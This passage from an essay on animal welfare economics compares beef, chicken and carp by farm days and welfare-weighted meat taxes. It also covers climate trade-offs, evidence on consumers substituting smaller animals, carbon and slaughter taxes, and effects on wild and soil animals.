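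(threshold − points) ÷ threshold

The researchers surveyed British adults to set the threshold, which is the number of points at which life stops being worth living. The median answer was 10 for the point at which life is "no longer worth living", but 7 for the point at which welfare is negative overall. The researchers then weight each animal's lifetime total by its cortical neurons and convert it into money, valuing a day of healthy human life at 402 euros. The result is a tax on meat from animals with bad lives and a subsidy for meat from animals with good ones.

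| | Intensively farmed chicken | Cow from a dairy herd | Cow from a beef herd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the farm | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| Welfare per day, threshold of 10 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Welfare per day, threshold of 7 | −1.3 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tax per kg, threshold of 10 | €13.58 | €0.06 | −€18.86 |
| Tax per kg, threshold of 7 | €29.03 | €54.17 | −€13.39 |

(A negative tax is a subsidy. The taxes also take account of transport and slaughter.)

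If cattle in beef herds have lives worth living and chickens do not, producing chicken harms animals and producing beef does not. Giving chickens a lower moral weight makes that harm smaller, but any weight above zero still leaves chicken worse than beef. Weighting chickens by Rethink Priorities' estimate instead of by neuron count raises the tax on chicken from about 14 to 1,432 euros per kilogram.

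The result for dairy herds shows how sensitive these figures are to the threshold. With a threshold of 7, beef from a dairy cow becomes almost twice as bad as chicken, because a slightly negative score adds up over about eight years. The figures also depend on the judgement of the two economists who assigned the scores, and they suggest that animal welfare experts could do the scoring in future.

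Better conditions can make chicken much less harmful. With a threshold of 10, the tax is about 34 euros on an intensively farmed chicken and about 2 euros on an organic one. But it is still about 33 euros on a "certified" chicken from a slower-growing breed. These chickens have somewhat better lives, but they spend longer in bad conditions because they live for 56 days instead of about 38.

### The same calculation for a carp

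Suppose that a farmed carp yields 0.75 kg of meat and lives for two years, which are assumed round figures. It then takes 480 carp to replace the cow:

480 × 730 = 350,400 days

350,400 ÷ 550 ≈ 637

Carp would be less harmful than beef only if a day were less than 1/637 as bad for the carp as for the cow. If we again use the pig's figures for the cow, carp is about 110 times as bad as beef on the 2023 medians and about 350 times as bad on the book's means.

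Weighting by neurons could reverse this. By Vinding's figures, an average fish has a million neurons and a farmed pig has 2.2 billion. If a carp had only a million neurons and a cow had as many as a pig, beef would be about three times as bad as carp. A carp is larger than most fish and probably has more neurons than average, but the choice of measure matters more here than it did for chickens.

Objections about life on farms apply less to wild-caught fish. *Animal Product Impact Scales 2026* (Bryant, 2026) estimates the animal lives and days of suffering behind different foods, and counts one day of suffering for each wild-caught fish used as feed. By that rule, 480 wild fish account for 480 days of suffering, compared with 550 for the cow, though as many fish die as with farmed carp.

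### When eating a large animal might be right

Faunalytics' *Size Matters* presents an argument by the philosopher Joel MacClellan that utilitarians must consider an animal's size when judging whether to kill it for food. Utilitarians weigh the pleasure of eating meat against the animal's suffering. Because a larger animal provides more meat, MacClellan argues, its size can determine whether the pleasure outweighs the suffering.

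For example, suppose that a kilogram of either meat gives people 10 units of pleasure, that raising and killing a cow causes 1,000 units of suffering, and that raising and killing a chicken causes 100:

Cow: 360 × 10 − 1,000 = 2,600

Chicken: 1.7 × 10 − 100 = −83

On these invented numbers, a utilitarian should approve of eating the cow and disapprove of eating the chicken, even though the cow suffers ten times as much.

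The argument is sound, but the 10 units of pleasure are easy to overestimate. People who don't eat beef will eat something else, so only the extra pleasure from beef counts. If beef gives 2 units more per kilogram than a bean stew, the cow's total becomes 720 − 1,000 = −280, and eating it is wrong too. A utilitarian could accept that beef is better than chicken and still think people should eat neither.

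MacClellan adds that market conditions matter. One person who buys less chicken may lower its price slightly, which leads others to buy more, so the number of chickens raised falls by less than the number that person stops eating. Faunalytics' *Animal Product Impact Scales* adjusts its estimates for this effect.

### Climate damage and wild animals

The usual objection to choosing beef is its effect on the climate. Our World in Data reports that beef causes about five times as many emissions per kilogram as chicken, so replacing a beef burger with a chicken one cuts the burger's carbon footprint by about 80 per cent.

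Espinosa and Treich's figures allow a rough comparison between this benefit and the harm to chickens. They assume that a kilogram of beef causes 30 kg of emissions, measured as carbon dioxide. If chicken causes a fifth as much, it saves 24 kg, worth about 1.36 euros at the carbon price they use. With a threshold of 10, a kilogram of chicken does about 13.50 euros more harm to animals than a kilogram of beef from a dairy herd. The carbon price would have to be about ten times as high, or roughly 560 euros a tonne, for the climate benefit to equal that extra harm. But with a threshold of 7, beef from a dairy herd is worse than chicken for both the climate and the animals.

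Similar conflicts occur within the farming of a single species. Our World in Data cites a British study in which eggs from caged hens had a carbon footprint about 16 per cent lower than eggs from other systems, and another study in which grass-fed beef caused about 20 per cent more emissions than grain-fed beef. Harriet Bartlett and colleagues found a few pig farms that did well on both emissions and welfare, so the conflict is common but not inevitable.

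Grazing and growing feed also affect wild animals. Espinosa and Treich cite a 2005 estimate by Matheny and Chan that beef deprives wild animals of more than 15 times as many years of life as chicken does. This counts strongly against beef if those years would have been good ones. If most wild animals die young and painfully, preventing some of those lives could count in beef's favour. Espinosa and Treich left wild animals out of their calculations but acknowledge that including them might reverse the result for beef.

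### Whether people switch to smaller animals

The comparison matters for campaigns and taxes only if people replace beef with chicken, but even a little replacement can cause a problem. A cow spends about 550 days on a farm and a chicken spends 42, so the total number of days animals spend on farms rises if people eat more than 13 extra chickens for each cow they stop eating. Thirteen chickens provide only about 6 per cent as much meat as one cow. The number of deaths rises if chicken replaces more than about half a per cent of the beef.

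Hankins, Thompkins and Troy looked for such replacement in a 2025 meta-analysis for Faunalytics and Bryant Research. Faunalytics' *Quantifying The Small Body Problem* reports that attempts to reduce people's consumption of animal products did not, overall, lead them to eat more small animals, though some individual attempts did. The attempts ranged from leaflets to university courses and cafeteria labels, and their results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. Only six used appeals to health, and only three took place in university classes, so the researchers could not reliably compare the different types.

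The attempts also did not reduce consumption of large animals overall. People who still eat as much beef as before don't need to replace it with anything, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a campaign succeeds. The most encouraging finding was that changes in how shops and restaurants present food, such as putting plant-based dishes more prominently on menus, were associated with lower consumption of small animals.

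Other evidence is more worrying. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* summarises a meta-analysis of randomised trials and concludes that red and processed meat seems easier to reduce than meat in general. *Meat taxes are super risky maybe we can make them work* describes an online supermarket experiment in which a tax and warning labels on red meat raised purchases of chicken by 12 per cent and cheese by 33 per cent, but did not affect purchases of tofu or plant-based meat. According to *Solutions to the small body problem*, UK consumption of red meat fell by 37 per cent between 2009 and 2019, while consumption of white meat rose by nearly 10 per cent. People may have replaced red meat with chicken, but chicken might have become more popular anyway.

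### Taxes on carbon and on slaughter

Economists disagree about whether a carbon tax on food would increase the number of animals killed. Zeijlmans (2024) modelled how Americans would change their purchases if the tax applied to all animal products. A higher price for beef pushes people towards chicken, but the tax also makes chicken more expensive. The second effect is stronger in the model, so people buy less beef, pork, chicken and farmed fish. A tax of $25 per tonne reduces emissions by 7.7 per cent but animal deaths by only 0.7 per cent, so a slightly stronger shift to chicken could make deaths rise instead. Zeijlmans warns against concluding that carbon taxes are great for animals, and says only that advocates shouldn't dismiss them immediately.

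Espinosa and Treich considered a French tax of 1.70 euros per kilogram on beef alone. They estimate that people would buy 19.2 per cent less beef, 0.8 per cent more chicken and 0.9 per cent more pork. If people start out eating equal weights of beef and chicken, about nine extra chickens would be killed for every cow spared. Nine chickens live for fewer than 400 days in total, which is shorter than one cow's life. More animals would therefore die but, leaving pork aside, the total number of days animals spend on farms would fall.

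Even so, Espinosa and Treich conclude that the tax would make things worse overall, mainly because fewer cattle in beef herds would have good lives. Someone who doesn't think we have a reason to create happy cattle can reject that conclusion and still accept all their estimates of what people would buy.

The two models give different results for chicken largely because only one includes a tax on it. We can estimate the effect of extending Espinosa and Treich's carbon price to chicken by using their figures for how French shoppers respond to prices. At a fifth of beef's emissions, chicken would cost about 6 per cent more. That increase would reduce chicken purchases by about 8.5 per cent, while the higher price of beef would raise them by 0.8 per cent, for a net fall of nearly 8 per cent.

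Exempting chicken could therefore do a lot of harm. The Environmental Law Institute's *A Tax on Meat* discusses a livestock levy that in practice covers only cows and pigs. It cites an estimate that a 1 per cent rise in the price of beef would lead American farmers to raise at least 12 million more chickens a year. Zeijlmans also considers a tax on each animal slaughtered, which would fall most heavily on meat from small animals. He finds this tax more efficient than a carbon tax if we count each animal's death as a harm of about $18.50 or more.

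### Giving up mammals first

Some advocates think replacing beef with chicken could be a step toward wider concern for animals. People tend to care about mammals first, then birds, then fish, much as participants did in the photograph survey by Miralles and colleagues. Someone who stops eating cows no longer has to defend eating them, and may then begin to question eating chickens.

This could be true of some people, but it would have to be true of many for the chickens to benefit. Suppose each person in a group eats 20 kg of beef and 20 kg of chicken a year. If they replace the beef with chicken, each of them eats about 12 more chickens a year. Those who later give up meat altogether eat about 12 fewer than they did at the start. So more than half the group must give up meat before the group eats fewer chickens a year than it originally did, and even then it has to make up for the extra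 chickens eaten in the meantime. Nobody has yet shown how many people go on to give up meat. The argument is stronger if a change in attitudes also leads to laws that protect chickens, which would help far more of them than one group's diet could.

### Effects on still smaller animals

Chickens are large compared with many other farmed animals. In a June 2025 essay listed by the EA Forum, Jim Buhler argues that welfare reforms for chickens may also contribute to the replacement problem. Reforms make chicken and eggs more expensive, so people may buy more fish and shrimp. In an earlier model, this effect was too small to worry about, but the conclusion reverses if the model uses Rethink Priorities' newer welfare ranges.

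A related dispute followed in September 2026, in the comments on JLRiedi's 2026 forum announcement of the updated impact scales. Vasco Grilo suggested leaving wild animals, including the fish used as feed, out of the estimates. He thought effects on soil invertebrates might be much larger than those on farmed animals, but he did not know whether expanding farmland makes these invertebrates better or worse off. Chris Bryant replied that the data already include a version without feed fish. He agreed that the wider effects would be extremely hard to predict. For example, if a tuna had not been caught, it would have eaten many other fish, some of which would have eaten fish too. Grilo answered that fish caught for feed might have suffered more if left in the sea.

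A rough calculation shows why Grilo takes soil animals seriously. If Vinding's 10^19 land arthropods were spread evenly over the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land, there would be about 67,000 on each square metre. A change in farming that added or removed 1 per cent of them would make a difference of about 670 arthropod-days per square metre every day. If each arthropod had the welfare range of a black soldier fly, 670 arthropod-days would have about the same weight as 26 chicken-days on the 2023 medians, and a kilogram of chicken takes about 25 days of a chicken's life. Most soil arthropods are much smaller than soldier flies and may be less likely to feel anything, so this probably overstates their importance. But farming uses many square metres for many days, and beef usually needs far more land than chicken.

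If such tiny effects add up, switching from chicken to beef to spare 212 birds could matter more for soil animals than for chickens, and nobody knows whether the effect on soil animals would be good or bad.
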